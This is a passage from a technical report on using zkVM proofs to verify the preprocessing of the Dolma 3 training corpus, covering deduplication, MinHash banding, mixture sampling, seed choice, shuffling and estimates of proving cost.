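The distinct values must be in strictly increasing order, so 3 cannot appear twice with a count of 1 each time. Every count must be nonzero, because otherwise the prover could add a value that was never in the original list. On a server with 24 virtual processors, a query that uses this proof took 2.5 seconds to prove with 60,000 rows and 9.9 seconds with 240,000. Proving time grew almost in proportion to the data, but Dolma 3's exact deduplication pass is about 160,000 times larger than the biggest test.

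These timings are for custom circuits, where comparing two numbers takes many range checks, so much of the paper's design is meant to avoid comparisons. Avoiding them matters less in a zkVM guest, because RISC-V compares two machine words in one instruction.

### Sorting across many runs

The 38.7 billion digests alone take up 1.2 terabytes, far too much for one guest. The product check still works because a product can be computed in pieces. Each run multiplies the factors for its own part of a list, and a final guest multiplies the partial results and compares the resulting products.

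All the runs must use the same z, and both lists must be fixed before anyone knows z. The developer therefore first commits to the original and sorted lists and hashes the two roots to get z. The runs then compute their partial products, and each run checks that its piece belongs to the committed list.

Identical texts have identical digests, so the developer can divide the sorted list into bins by the first 16 bits of the digest. This gives 65,536 bins of about 590,000 documents each. At 48 bytes per record, a bin takes up 28 megabytes, which fits easily in a 32-bit guest. The run for each bin checks that every digest has the right first 16 bits, that the list is in order, and that it keeps one copy of each text. All copies of a text fall in the same bin, so the runs can proceed in parallel.

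Ordinary deduplication software already works this way. The Allen Institute for AI's *Duplodocus CLI* documents the Rust tool that the institute used for Dolma 3. For large datasets, the tool groups documents into bins by hash, then prunes each bin. *Optimized code for text de-duplication, written in Rust* describes another Rust library, dupekit, which comes with benchmarks for hashing and MinHash. Either could supply code for a guest, but Duplodocus is designed for fast local disks, so its file handling would have to stay in the host.

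The extra checking adds little work. If a field multiplication takes about eight instructions, combining the parts of each record and multiplying the factors takes about 1,000 cycles per document for both lists together. Hashing the 3,000-character document from the previous section took about 3,300 cycles.

### Which copy stays

*Olmo 3* describes deduplication that keeps an arbitrary copy of each text. Deduplicating within each of the 104 crawls removed 24% of the documents, and deduplicating across all the crawls removed another 43%. A proof does not have to repeat both passes, because any method that keeps one copy of each text leaves the same set of texts.

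The metadata may differ, though. The same article might appear on a newspaper's site, which forbids AI training, and on a site that copied it and claims a permissive licence. If the rule lets the developer keep any copy, they can choose the one with the permissive licence, and the proof will still be valid.

A fixed rule prevents this. The guest can sort by text digest, then crawl date, then position in the input, and keep the first record in each group. *PoneglyphDB* (2024), a system for proving database queries, similarly combines several columns into one composite value before checking the order. Its prover can use any sorting algorithm because the proof covers only the sorted result.

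The developer may also have used a different hash from the guest. *Olmo 3* describes a 128-bit hash of each text, and the guest would probably use SHA-256, which has a precompile. The chance of an accidental 128-bit collision among 38.7 billion documents is about 2 in 10^18, so in practice both hashes give the same duplicates. If the 128-bit hash is not cryptographic, however, someone might be able to deliberately write a page that collides with another page and causes its removal.

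### MinHash signatures

Near-copies have unrelated digests, so sorting the digests does not bring them together. MinHash is the usual way to find them. *LSHBloom* (2024) lists GPT-3, Gopher, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 among the models whose developers used MinHash to prepare training data.

The method starts by turning each document into a set of short word sequences. With sequences of two words, two lines from a recipe become:

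```
mix the flour and the sugar:    mix the, the flour, flour and, and the, the sugar
mix the flour and the butter:   mix the, the flour, flour and, and the, the butter
```

The lines contain six distinct sequences in total and share four of them, so their Jaccard similarity, the number shared divided by the total, is 4/6, or about 0.67.

The program then hashes every sequence and keeps only the smallest hash from each document. Each of the six sequences is equally likely to have the smallest hash. The two documents' smallest hashes match if that sequence is one of the four they share, and differ if it is "the sugar" or "the butter". The chance of a match is therefore 4/6, the same as the similarity. The program repeats this with many hash functions to build a list of smallest hashes for each document, called its signature. The share of matching entries in the two signatures estimates the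 similarity.

Comparing every pair of signatures would be infeasible, since the 12.8 billion documents left after exact deduplication form about 8 × 10^19 pairs. Banding avoids this by splitting each signature into groups of entries, called bands. Two documents become a candidate pair if they agree on every entry in at least one band.

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used sequences of five words and 112 hash functions, in 14 bands of 8, for FineWeb, a public dataset of web text. For two documents with similarity s, the chance that all r entries in a band match is s^r. The chance that at least one of b bands matches is:

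```
1 − (1 − s^r)^b
```

For s = 0.75, r = 8 and b = 14:

```
0.75^8        =  0.100     one band matches
1 − 0.100     =  0.900     that band does not match
0.900^14      =  0.228     none of the 14 bands match
1 − 0.228     =  0.772     at least one band matches
```

Penedo and colleagues report the same figure, 77%. *DataComp-LM* (2024) gives FineWeb's settings as 14 bands of 9, which would lower the figure to 66%. An auditor should therefore take the settings from the committed configuration rather than from a description.

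Adding bands increases the number of pairs found, and adding entries per band reduces it. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes using 9,000 hash functions, which gives a much sharper cut-off. The last row of the table gives the estimated cycles needed to compute the signature of a 500-word page, at ten cycles per hash.

| | FineWeb | Dolma 3 web text | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
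| Bands × entries | 14 × 8 | 26 × 11 | 450 × 20 |
| Match at similarity 0.6 | 21% | 9% | 2% |
| Match at 0.75 | 77% | 67% | 76% |
| Match at 0.8 | 92% | 90% | 99% |
| Cycles per page | 0.6 million | 1.4 million | 45 million |

Hints do not help much with signatures, because even if the host supplies the smallest hash, the guest still has to hash every sequence to confirm that none gives a smaller one. Finding the candidates is easier. The guest hashes each band into a short key, and the host sorts the keys for the whole corpus. Documents that agree on a band then have the same key and sit next to each other, so the sorting check from exact deduplication also works, but the list is longer because each document has one record per band. With Dolma 3's settings, 12.8 billion documents would produce 333 billion records.

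*ZK-Value* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published work to a proof of this step. It proves how much each provider's data contributes to a model, but it does not remove duplicates. It uses SimHash, a relative of MinHash that works on lists of numbers, to place similar records in the same bucket, and proves the counts in each bucket instead of the distances between all pairs. Its prover was 12.6 to 68.1 times faster than specialised alternatives.

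### Clusters that cross shards

Penedo and colleagues merge overlapping candidate pairs into clusters and keep one document from each cluster at random. If A matches B and B matches C, all three go in the same cluster, even if A and C don't match. A single cluster can hold hundreds of thousands of pages from all over the corpus.

Duplodocus finds clusters with a union-find, a data structure that repeatedly merges groups that share a member. This step runs on one machine after many machines have computed the signatures. Running it in a guest would be slow, but the host can run it outside the proof and supply the answer as a hint. Under Dolma 3's rule of keeping the latest copy, the hints for four documents might be:

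| Document | Crawled | Copy kept | Steps to that copy | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2019 | C | 2 | matches B in band 3 |
| B | 2021 | C | 1 | matches C in band 9 |
| C | 2024 | C | 0 | |
| D | 2020 | D | 0 | |

The run that computes A's signature attaches A's hints to all its band records. Sorting then brings A's record for band 3 next to B's, even if the two documents started in different shards. The run that handles this part of the sorted list makes two checks:

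- All records with the same key name the same kept copy.
- A document that uses this band as its link has a neighbour with the same key that is one step closer to the kept copy.

If the host tried to keep A as well by naming A as its own kept copy, A's record in band 3 would disagree with B's. If the host instead tried to get rid of D by claiming that it is a copy of C, D would need a link to a document closer to C, and it has none. The step numbers also stop two unwanted documents from using each other as links, since each would have to be one step closer than the other. Ma and colleagues use the same idea to prove shortest paths, linking each point on a path to the point before it and requiring the distance to fall at every step.

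The date rule needs only local checks. A's run confirms that A's date is no later than the date listed for C, and C's run confirms that the listed date is correct. All records with the same key must carry the same date for the kept copy. Ties go to the document that comes first in the input. If the rule keeps a random copy, as FineWeb's does, a number derived from a seed and the document can replace the date.

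In a large cluster, the guest can check that all records point to the same kept copy by comparing each record with the next. For a hundred thousand pages with the same band key, this takes 99,999 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take about five billion.

Dolma 3 adds another stage because MinHash sometimes matches documents that are not very similar. This stage computes the true Jaccard similarity within each candidate cluster, using sequences of three tokens. For clusters with fewer than 500 documents, it compares every pair. A cluster of 400 has 79,800 pairs, but if all 400 documents are linked, the guest can prove this by confirming 399 links. If they split into two groups of 200, the guest must confirm 398 links within the groups and make 40,000 comparisons to show that no document in one group matches any in the other.

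For larger clusters, Dolma 3 uses a stricter MinHash with 200 bands of 31 hashes. Computing that signature for a 500-word page would take about 31 million cycles, more than 20 times as many as the first signature.

### Removing too much and leaving too much

Proving that deduplication removed nothing wrongly is separate from proving that it missed no duplicates. A program that keeps every document removes nothing wrongly, and a program that deletes all but one document leaves no duplicates. An auditor needs the first proof if they suspect that the developer used deduplication to hide inconvenient pages, and the second if they worry that a model will memorize text it has seen many times.

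The first claim takes much less work to prove than the second. For each removed document, the host points to a similar one, and the guest compares the two. Near-duplicate removal in Dolma 3 discards about three billion documents, so the guest would need about three billion comparisons. The second claim covers every document, including those without duplicates, so the guest has to compute 12.8 billion signatures and check the sorted list of band keys.

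The method of comparison can widen the gap. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) describes confirming MinHash candidates by edit similarity, which depends on the fewest word insertions, deletions and changes needed to turn one text into the other. The host can help prove that two texts are similar by supplying a list of edits, which the guest can check in one pass. But proving that they are not similar requires the guest to show that no list of edits is short enough, which normally means running the full calculation.

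Both claims are only as strong as the declared rule. FineWeb's settings miss 23% of document pairs with similarity 0.75, so "no duplicate was missed" can only mean that no two documents in the output match under the rule. Clusters complicate the claim that each removed document duplicates a kept one. If A and B have similarity 0.8, and so do B and C, then A and C can have similarity as low as 0.6. A correct program may therefore remove A and keep C, although they are not near-copies. The proof should state that a chain of matches connects each removed document to a kept one.

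Shards limit the second claim even more. If Dolma 3 assigns documents to its 32 shards at random, a document and its only near-copy end up in different shards 97% of the time, and both survive. Sharding also means that the earlier exact pass removes identical copies that MinHash would never compare. *Olmo 3* calls the exact pass technically redundant, which would be true if MinHash covered the whole corpus.

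Developers may deliberately deduplicate within smaller groups. Penedo and colleagues first removed near-duplicates across all 96 crawls, which left 4 trillion tokens and barely improved their test models. Deduplicating each crawl separately left 20 trillion tokens and gave better results. In an old crawl they examined, the global method had kept worse pages than it removed. An auditor therefore needs to know within which groups the data was deduplicated. The configuration should also include the rule that assigns documents to groups, because otherwise a developer could protect any duplicate by moving it to another group.

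Deduplication with a Bloom filter, which DataComp-LM uses instead of MinHash, is harder to split into separate runs. The filter is a compact record of the text seen so far, and the program compares each new document with it. The result depends on the order in which documents are read, and each run must start with the filter the previous run produced. The host can supply these intermediate filters so the runs can be proved in parallel, but every run then has to load and check a large filter.

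### Repeated passages

Dolma 3 finds repeated passages of 500 bytes or more with a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted by the text that starts there. Sorting puts the positions where repeated passages start next to each other.

The host can supply the sorted list, and the guest can check its order without reading long passages. The guest compares the first letters of each pair of neighbouring entries. If they match, it moves one letter ahead in both and looks up which of those two positions comes first in the list. It then has to check which neighbours share 500 bytes.

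The difficulty is the length of the list, which has one entry per byte, or about 42 trillion for the web text, compared with 333 billion records for MinHash. The text is split into 57 shards according to the main part of *Olmo 3* and 56 according to the appendix. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that such splitting makes the result depend on how the corpus was divided. To reproduce the published root, a guest needs the exact number of shards and the assignment of text to them.

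### Applying the mixture

The proof only has to show that the developer applied the mixture weights in the configuration. It does not have to cover the search for those weights.

For web text, Dolma 3 ranks pages by quality within each of 24 topics and divides each topic into 20 equal buckets. It drops the bottom 40% and repeats the higher-quality buckets more often. The number of copies follows a curve, but the developer can list one rate for each of the 480 buckets, so the guest doesn't have to evaluate the curve.

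A page's rank depends on other documents, since it is in the top 5% only if 95% of pages score lower. A global sort would work, but counting is easier. The host supplies the cut-off scores, each run counts its pages above and below them, and a final guest adds up the counts and checks that each part of the ranking has the right size. The rule also needs a way to break ties at a cut-off.

Rates are rarely whole numbers. The arXiv papers in Dolma 3 grow from 21.4 to 50.8 billion tokens, a factor of 2.37. A simple rule would include every paper twice and a random 37% of them a third time. To decide which papers get the third copy, the guest can hash a seed together with each paper's leaf and treat the digest as a fraction between 0 and 1:

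```
u = H(seed | leaf) / 2^256
copies = 3 if u < 0.37, otherwise 2
```

A paper with u = 0.21 gets three copies, and one with u = 0.58 gets two. Each decision needs only the seed and the paper, so the developer can again prove batches in any order. Each run also counts the tokens it includes from each source, and the final guest outputs the totals for the auditor to compare with the declared weights. Akgül and colleagues include similar counters in their fine-tuning proofs to enforce a quota for each source in every epoch (one pass through the data).

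The counting formula from exact deduplication can also show that the finished mix contains the declared number of copies of each document. One side adds up each document's fraction multiplied by its declared number of copies, and the other adds up one fraction for every entry in the mix.

### Choosing a favourable seed

A developer who can choose the seed for random sampling can search for one that drops particular documents, without declaring a filter for them. Dolma 3 cuts Wikipedia from 3.69 to 2.51 billion tokens, so a random rule would drop about 32% of its articles. A random seed drops ten particular articles with probability 0.32^10, or about one in 89,000. To test a seed, the developer hashes it with each article's leaf and stops at the first article that is kept, so a laptop would find a suitable seed in about a second.

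Seed searches are much less effective at changing overall proportions. Suppose a rule draws 10,000 pages from a large pool in which half the pages favour one political party. A typical sample has about 5,000 such pages, give or take 50. The best of a million seeds would give about 5,240, or 52.4%. An auditor should therefore worry more about a few specific documents than about the general balance of a large sample.

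MinHash also has a seed, which determines its hash functions. The sample settings in allenai's documentation set "permutation_seed" to 42. With FineWeb's settings and a random seed, MinHash misses a pair of documents with similarity 0.75 about 23% of the time. A developer who wants to keep both documents in each of three such pairs would need to try about 84 seeds on average.

A public randomness beacon prevents these searches because the developer commits to the corpus, the program and the configuration before the beacon publishes its number. The configuration should name one future release of the beacon. The guest can hash the beacon's number with the input root and a label such as "sampling" or "shuffling" to get a separate seed for each purpose.

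The developer now gets one draw instead of as many as it likes, so its chance of losing the ten Wikipedia articles falls to one in 89,000. It could still publish thousands of slightly different commitments and later use only the one that suits it best. So the auditor needs to see every commitment the developer made for that corpus and ask why it abandoned any of them.

The developer must also set the weights before learning the seed. Otherwise, it could use each article's value of u to change a rate slightly and include or exclude an article near the boundary. Olmo 3's developers set their weights in three rounds while some sources were still changing. A developer working this way could use one beacon number for deduplication and, after settling the weights, a later one for mixing.

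Akgül and colleagues' system can select training batches publicly, so that anyone can replay the selection, or privately, so that the proof hides which examples were chosen. With private selection, outsiders cannot replay the process and have to rely on the proof that the selection followed the rule.

### Shuffling

Shuffling can affect which data a model is trained on, as well as the order. The developers of Olmo 3 stopped the first stage of training for the larger model after 5.5 trillion of the mix's 5.93 trillion tokens, so the shuffle determined which 7% of the mix was left out of that stage. In the next stage, they trained the model twice with different seeds for the data order and averaged the resulting weights, so a full account of its training would need both seeds.

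Many programs shuffle a list by swapping one pair of items at a time, which is hard to divide between runs. Shuffling by sorting is easier to prove. The guest gives each item a random key by hashing the shuffling seed, the item's leaf and its copy number. Without the copy number, identical copies would get the same key and end up side by side. The host then sorts the items by key, and the guest runs the same permutation and order checks as for exact deduplication.

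The items also have to match what the training program reads. Olmo 3 initially trains on sequences of 8,192 tokens, so a long document can span several sequences. If the training program shuffles sequences instead of documents, the guest has to cut the text into sequences first and give each one its own leaf. If the program reshuffles for every epoch, each epoch needs its own seed, which the guest can derive by adding the epoch number to the label.

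## Estimating the cost for a whole corpus

To convert cycle counts into a cost, a developer needs to know how many cycles a GPU can prove per second and how much the GPU costs per hour. A search in December 2026 found no published proving speed for a text pipeline, so an estimate has to start from timings of other workloads.

### Measured workloads

Ray and El Jazmi (2025), in *Computational Attestations of Polynomial Integrity Towards Verifiable Machine-Learning*, used RISC Zero to prove a guest program that fits a line to 50,000 synthetic hospital records, predicting a patient's bill from their age. The program also adds the random noise needed for differential privacy, which limits how much a result can reveal about any one person. Proving took six minutes on a laptop with an RTX 4070 GPU, and verification took 0.17 seconds. A 2024 version, *Computational Attestations of Polynomial Integrity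 Towards Verifiable Machine Learning*, reports 55 minutes to prove 60,000 records on the same model of GPU and 47 seconds to verify the proof.

Per record, the later version is more than seven times faster. Part of the gain came from replacing floating-point numbers with fixed-point ones, which cut the proving time from 858 to 360 seconds. The switch also let 1,400 records fit in the GPU's memory at once, up from 175.

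Loading the data had also been slow, because the guest spent 232 million cycles decoding and checking records that the host passed in through RISC Zero's normal input channel. Ray and El Jazmi compiled the data into the guest instead, and loading fell to about 640 cycles. This would be a poor choice for a training corpus, because the program identifier would depend on the documents. Every batch would have a different identifier, and an auditor could not recompute it without the text. A guest that processes text can avoid most of the decoding by reading its input as raw bytes.

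The six minutes cover 36 separate proofs, one per batch, and the verifier averages the 36 fitted lines. At eight bytes per record, the dataset would take up only 400 kilobytes. The deduplicated web text in Dolma 3 is about 90 million times larger.

*PAC to the Future* reports cycle counts but no proving or verification times. For K-means, a method that groups points into clusters, the count rises linearly with the number of samples, which supports extrapolating from small runs. Loops in a RISC-V guest can depend on the input, but the paper assumes that they cannot in RISC Zero, so its guests run a fixed number of rounds. A version that stopped once the clusters settled might need fewer cycles.

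The largest workloads come from blockchains. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds* (2026) describes an October trial in which OpenVM proved blocks from an Ethereum test network. The trial used 16 RTX 5090 cards, eight for each of two Ethereum clients (programs that process blocks), and had produced more than 36,000 proofs. At 6 to 7 seconds per proof on eight cards, one block takes about 52 GPU-seconds.

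Porting a text filter is closer to the Bitcoin project described in *Running Core's real consensus code inside a zkVM* (Defenwcyke, 2026), which compiled Bitcoin's existing C++ validation code for RISC Zero with very few changes. SHA-256 goes through a precompile, but the signature checks, which make up most of the computation, run as ordinary instructions.

| Workload | zkVM | GPUs | Proving time | Verification time |
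|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private regression, 60,000 records (2024) | RISC Zero | 1 laptop RTX 4070 | 55 minutes | 47 seconds |
| Private regression, 50,000 records (2025) | RISC Zero | 1 laptop RTX 4070 | 6 minutes | 0.17 seconds |
| K-means and similar, small datasets (2026) | RISC Zero | none given | cycles only | none given |
| Bitcoin block with 670 inputs (2026) | RISC Zero | 2 L40S | 55 minutes | milliseconds |
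| Ethereum test block (October 2026) | OpenVM | 8 RTX 5090 | 6–7 seconds | none given |

### Speeds and prices

In Defenwcyke's measurements, each Bitcoin input (a coin being spent) takes about 2.1 million cycles, which an L40S card proves in about 2.7 seconds, or about 780,000 cycles per second. One provider rents the card for $0.97 an hour (Mills, 2026, *Rent L40S for LFM2.5-24B-A2B. MiniCPM-V-4.7 only finished on Blackwell*), so proving a billion cycles would cost about 35 cents.

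The best independent figures for SP1 come from Oshitani's *Measuring Per-Opcode Proving Time*. Oshitani works at Nethermind, an Ethereum engineering company. Taiko, which runs a blockchain network, funded the study. The study tested SP1 5.2.3 and RISC Zero 3.0.4, a later release than the 3.0.3 that L2BEAT records. On four RTX 4090 cards, proving one of the simplest Ethereum instructions took 63 nanoseconds per SP1 cycle, or about 4 million cycles per second per card.

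OpenVM's developer reports much higher speeds. On CoreMark, a standard test program for small processors, one RTX 5090 proved 19.4 million cycles per second, and a cluster of 64 proved 964 million, or about 15 million per card (Sun 2026, *Faster Real-Time Proving with OpenVM 2.0 Beta*). CoreMark is ordinary code with no cryptography to speed up, so it is a better guide to text processing than Ethereum blocks are.

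Developers can buy proofs instead of renting GPUs. Boundless, a marketplace for RISC Zero proofs, reports a median price of $0.04 per billion cycles, about 73% lower than at its launch. SP1's equivalent marketplace has no fixed price per cycle. According to Succinct, it charges a base fee plus a rate per "prover gas unit", a measure of the computing resources a proof uses. Provers bid for each job, and customers pay in the network's own token, so a developer would need to request bids on a sample batch to learn the price in dollars.

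### The sum for 60 trillion bytes

The number of GPU-seconds is:

```
GPU-seconds = bytes × cycles per byte ÷ cycles proved per second per GPU
```

This estimate is for a corpus of 6 × 10^13 bytes, or about 13 trillion tokens at Dolma 3's rate of 4.5 bytes per token. The assumptions are that preprocessing takes 500 cycles per byte, that a GPU proves either 1 million or 10 million cycles per second, and that it rents for $2 an hour.

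```
6 × 10^13 bytes × 500               =  3 × 10^16 cycles

3 × 10^16 ÷ 10^6  =  3 × 10^10 s    =  8.3 million GPU-hours    =  $16.7 million
3 × 10^16 ÷ 10^7  =  3 × 10^9 s     =  0.83 million GPU-hours   =  $1.7 million
```

With 1,000 GPUs, the slower case would take more than 11 months and the faster one about five weeks. Here is the same sum with measured speeds and market prices:

| Basis | Cycles per second per GPU | GPU price per hour | Price per billion cycles | Total |
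|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow assumption | 1 million | $2 (assumed) | $0.56 | $16.7 million |
| RISC Zero on an L40S | 0.78 million | $0.97 | $0.35 | $10.4 million |
| SP1 on an RTX 4090 | 4 million | $2 (assumed) | $0.14 | $4.2 million |
| Fast assumption | 10 million | $2 (assumed) | $0.056 | $1.7 million |
| Boundless | | | $0.04 | $1.2 million |
| OpenVM on an RTX 5090 | 19.4 million | $2 (assumed) | $0.029 | $0.9 million |

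The two independent measurements fall between the assumed speeds or slightly below them. Only the vendor's benchmark exceeds 10 million cycles per second.

Boundless charges about a ninth of what the Bitcoin measurement implies, though both use RISC Zero. Provers on the marketplace may own cheaper cards or have better-tuned software. But the median price is for ordinary requests, and a job of this size might be priced differently. Boundless says it can prove 400 trillion cycles a day, so proving the corpus would take the whole network 75 days. Boundless also estimates that proving every transaction on Base would cost about $750,000 a year. At $0.04 per billion cycles, proving the corpus would cost about as much as proving 19 months of Base transactions.

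GPU prices are uncertain too. Tunguz (2026) reports in *GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks* that the rental price of Nvidia's B200 rose from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour in the spring of 2026. Gaming cards such as the RTX 5090 can be much cheaper. Sun puts the cost of proving an Ethereum block at $0.01, for an average of 4.4 seconds on 16 cards, which implies about $0.50 per GPU-hour.

### Starting from the raw crawl

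Sixty trillion bytes is the size of a corpus after cleaning, but the filter also has to read the documents it removes. For Dolma 3, the full input is 252.6 billion extracted documents. The web pages that remain after filtering average 3,760 bytes, and the filter removes many short ones, so 3,000 bytes is a reasonable guess for the average before filtering. The input is then about 7.6 × 10^14 bytes, nearly 13 times the 60 trillion. At 500 cycles per byte, the cost rises to $21 million at the faster assumed speed and $211 million at the slower one.

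Later stages process fewer pages because earlier ones drop some, so estimating cycles stage by stage is more accurate. The table combines the number of pages at each stage with the earlier sections' cycle estimates for a 500-word page. It also uses two new assumptions: 100 cycles per byte for the blocklist, length and repetition rules, and 500 cycles per position in the sorted list used to find repeated passages.

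| Work | Quantity | Cycles each | Total cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language identification, with integers | 252.6 billion pages | 550,000 | 1.4 × 10^17 |
| Other filters | 252.6 billion pages | 300,000 (assumed) | 7.6 × 10^16 |
| Repeated-passage removal | 42 trillion positions | 500 (assumed) | 2.1 × 10^16 |
| MinHash signatures | 12.8 billion pages | 1.4 million | 1.8 × 10^16 |
| Hashing each stage's input and output | 395 billion pages | 3,300 | 1.3 × 10^15 |
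| Tokenization | 9.7 billion pages | 54,000 | 5 × 10^14 |
| Checking sorted lists for deduplication | 372 billion records | 1,000 | 4 × 10^14 |
| Total | | | 2.6 × 10^17 |

The total is about a third lower than the flat-rate estimate. At $2 per GPU-hour, the proof costs $14 million if each GPU proves 10 million cycles per second and $142 million if each proves 1 million. At Boundless's price, it would cost about $10 million and use the network's full capacity for nearly two years.

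Filtering the raw pages takes more than four-fifths of the cycles. Deduplication is harder to design a proof for, but it takes only about 15% of the cycles because filtering has already removed most pages. The total overstates the work in one respect, since Dolma 3 applies its length and repetition rules before it identifies languages, so fewer pages need language identification. If those rules dropped half the pages, the total would fall by 27%. But the table omits the exact similarity comparisons within clusters of near-copies and the cycles RISC Zero spends loading memory pages.

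Two choices could raise the cost far more than any of these details. If the language classifier stayed in floating point, its cost would grow 15- to 34-fold at RISC Zero's rates, and the whole pipeline would cost between $120 million and $270 million even at the faster speed. The cost would also rise if the developer started the claim from the original HTML instead of the extracted text. If a page's HTML is 20 times as long as its text and extraction takes 50 cycles per byte, extraction alone would need 7.6 × 10^17 cycles, three times the table's total.

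### Hashing, recursion and execution

With the SHA-256 precompile, hashing accounts for only half a percent of the cycles, even though several stages read and write each surviving page.

The cost of recursion is much harder to estimate. In Defenwcyke's test, combining 16 partial proofs of the block took 27 of the 55 minutes. If a preprocessing job had the same proportions, recursion would roughly double its cost.

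Large batches should keep the share much lower. Suppose each filtering batch has 10,000 pages and takes 8.5 billion cycles, or 850 GPU-seconds at the faster speed. Combining two finished proofs takes seconds in Defenwcyke's system. At ten GPU-seconds per merge, combining the proofs for all 25 million batches would take about 70,000 GPU-hours, which adds around 1%. Merging segments within a batch adds more time, unless the quoted speed already includes it. The last step, wrapping the final proof in Groth16, is done once and takes about six seconds on Succinct's network.

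The order of merging also matters. An early version of Defenwcyke's software let provers merge any two neighbouring ranges of blocks, and they performed 581 merges to cover 96 blocks, whereas merging in a tree takes only 95.

The estimate must also include the cost of running the guest on ordinary processors. At 3 billion instructions per second, a single core would take about 24,000 hours to run 2.6 × 10^17 cycles. An interpreter as slow as the one Shukla measured would need 700,000 to 950,000 core-hours. Even that would cost less than $50,000 at an assumed 5 cents per core-hour, so execution affects the schedule more than the budget.

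### Why cycle counts mislead

All these calculations assume that every cycle takes the same time to prove. Oshitani tested this by building Ethereum blocks that differed only in how often they used one operation, then measuring how much the proving time grew. For any single operation, proving time grew roughly in proportion to the number of cycles, but the time per cycle varied widely between operations. In SP1, each cycle took 63 nanoseconds to prove for a simple instruction and about 930 for an elliptic-curve addition, nearly 15 times as long.

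The likely reason is precompiles. A guest may spend only a few cycles calling one, but the prover still has to fill in the precompile's own table, and the RISC-V cycle count leaves out most of that work. A text filter calls few precompiles apart from SHA-256, so its time per cycle should be closer to the lower figure. But the speed of proving SHA-256 varies between systems. Oshitani found that RISC Zero proved Ethereum's SHA-256 operation about ten times faster than SP1 did, though SP1 was about 12 times faster on Keccak, another hash function. The half-percent estimate for hashing is therefore more likely to hold on RISC Zero.

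RISC Zero's paging also weakens the link between cycles and time, and a run that slightly overflows one segment starts another. Gassmann and colleagues found that SP1's proving times varied more from run to run, partly because they had to reach its closed-source GPU prover over a remote connection. They repeated each measurement at least ten times.

Succinct warns that the time to get a proof from its network does not grow in proportion to the work, because the network splits larger jobs across more machines. Adding GPUs to a job usually wastes some of their capacity. In Sun's tests of OpenVM 2.0 Beta, an average Ethereum block took 6.5 seconds on eight GPUs and 4.7 seconds on 16, so doubling the number of GPUs raised the cost per block by about 45%. Ethereum's validators need proofs within seconds, but an auditor of training data can wait for weeks, so a developer can reduce the cost by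 using as few GPUs per batch as memory allows.

Even with perfect cycle counts, an average taken from a few documents can be far off. An update to *Running Core's real consensus code inside a zkVM* gives times for 501-input chunks of one Bitcoin block. Among the first ten chunks, the fastest took 0.58 seconds per input and the slowest took 15.29. The average was 4.6 seconds, well above the 2.7 seconds Defenwcyke used in an earlier forecast. Some inputs need one signature check and others several, and similar transactions tend to be grouped together in a block. Web crawls have the same problem, because pages from one site or in one language often appear together.

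Public benchmarks help in choosing a zkVM. Ethproofs, the leaderboard that zkSecurity describes, compares the speed and cost of proving Ethereum blocks. Aligned Layer's *Neutral, standardized benchmarking of zkVM proving times* found that SP1 was faster than RISC Zero on Ethereum blocks, while a third system, Pico, was fastest at Keccak on ordinary processors. Neither benchmark includes a text-processing test, so they cannot replace a trial.

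The developer can get a much better estimate by proving 100 batches chosen at random from the whole crawl and measuring the GPU-seconds per byte. With 10,000 pages per batch, the trial would cost about $50 to $500 under the assumptions above.

### The million-fold overhead

In 2025, Justin Thaler of a16z crypto estimated that proving a program in a zkVM took almost a million times as many processor cycles as running it. With that overhead, a laptop core that runs 3 billion cycles per second would prove about 3,000 cycles of the program per second. He measured the overhead on ordinary processors, without GPUs or precompiles, to see how efficient the proof systems themselves were.

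Thaler set a first target of 100,000, which he expected a few zkVMs to reach that year, and a second of 10,000, which he expected within another year or so. Georghiades and Thaler later announced in *Jolt gets a 6× speedup* that Jolt, the zkVM Thaler works on, had become six times faster. Lattice Jolt would meet the second target at the roughly 10,000 that a16z crypto gives for it, but that figure is the company's estimate for its own system. The RISC Zero and SP1 speeds above come from GPUs, so they do not show whether those two zkVMs have improved as much.

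GPU proving of Ethereum blocks has improved by about the same factor. In May 2025, SP1 Hypercube took an average of 10.3 seconds per block on 200 RTX 4090 cards, or 2,060 GPU-seconds, according to The Block's *Succinct introduces zkVM ‘SP1 Hypercube,’ claims real-time Ethereum proving*. Later that year, Succinct announced real-time proving with 16 GPUs. By July 2026, Sun reported that a preview version of OpenVM averaged 5 seconds per block on four RTX 5090s, or 20 GPU-seconds.

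Prices fell too. Aligned Layer's *The year of zkVM real-time proving* reports that ZKCloud was proving blocks for 50 cents to $2 each in April 2025. A year later, Sun's figure was one cent.

Text pipelines will not have gained as much from these advances. Newer cards account for some of the improvement, and developers have written precompiles to speed up the many hashes and signatures in Ethereum blocks. OpenVM's speed on CoreMark roughly doubled between January and April 2026, but this is only one system over three months.

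### Running, proving and training

Thaler also explained how such a large overhead can be affordable. Companies advertised that they could prove all of Ethereum's activity for less than a million dollars a year. He pointed out that an Ethereum node does only about $25 worth of computing in a year, so even a 40,000-fold increase brings the cost to about $1 million, which a large network can pay.

Text preprocessing is similar because it is also cheap to run. The 24,000 core-hours for the Dolma 3 pipeline would cost about $1,200 at 5 cents each. Proving the same work for $14 million would cost about 12,000 times as much. A real pipeline also has to store and move hundreds of terabytes, and might cost ten times as much to run, but that would still be a small fraction of the cost of the proof.

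A developer will probably care more about how the proof compares with the training run. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per model parameter per token. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, and the first stage of its training used 5.5 trillion tokens:

```
6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion             =  1.06 × 10^24 operations
at 4 × 10^14 operations per second        =  730,000 GPU-hours
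at $2 per GPU-hour                        =  $1.5 million
```

The figure of 4 × 10^14 operations per second is an assumed speed for a data-centre GPU such as Nvidia's H100. On these figures, proving the preprocessing would cost nearly ten times as much as the training itself, and nearly 100 times as much at the slower proving speed. A non-profit such as the Allen Institute for AI could hardly justify spending that much on proofs.

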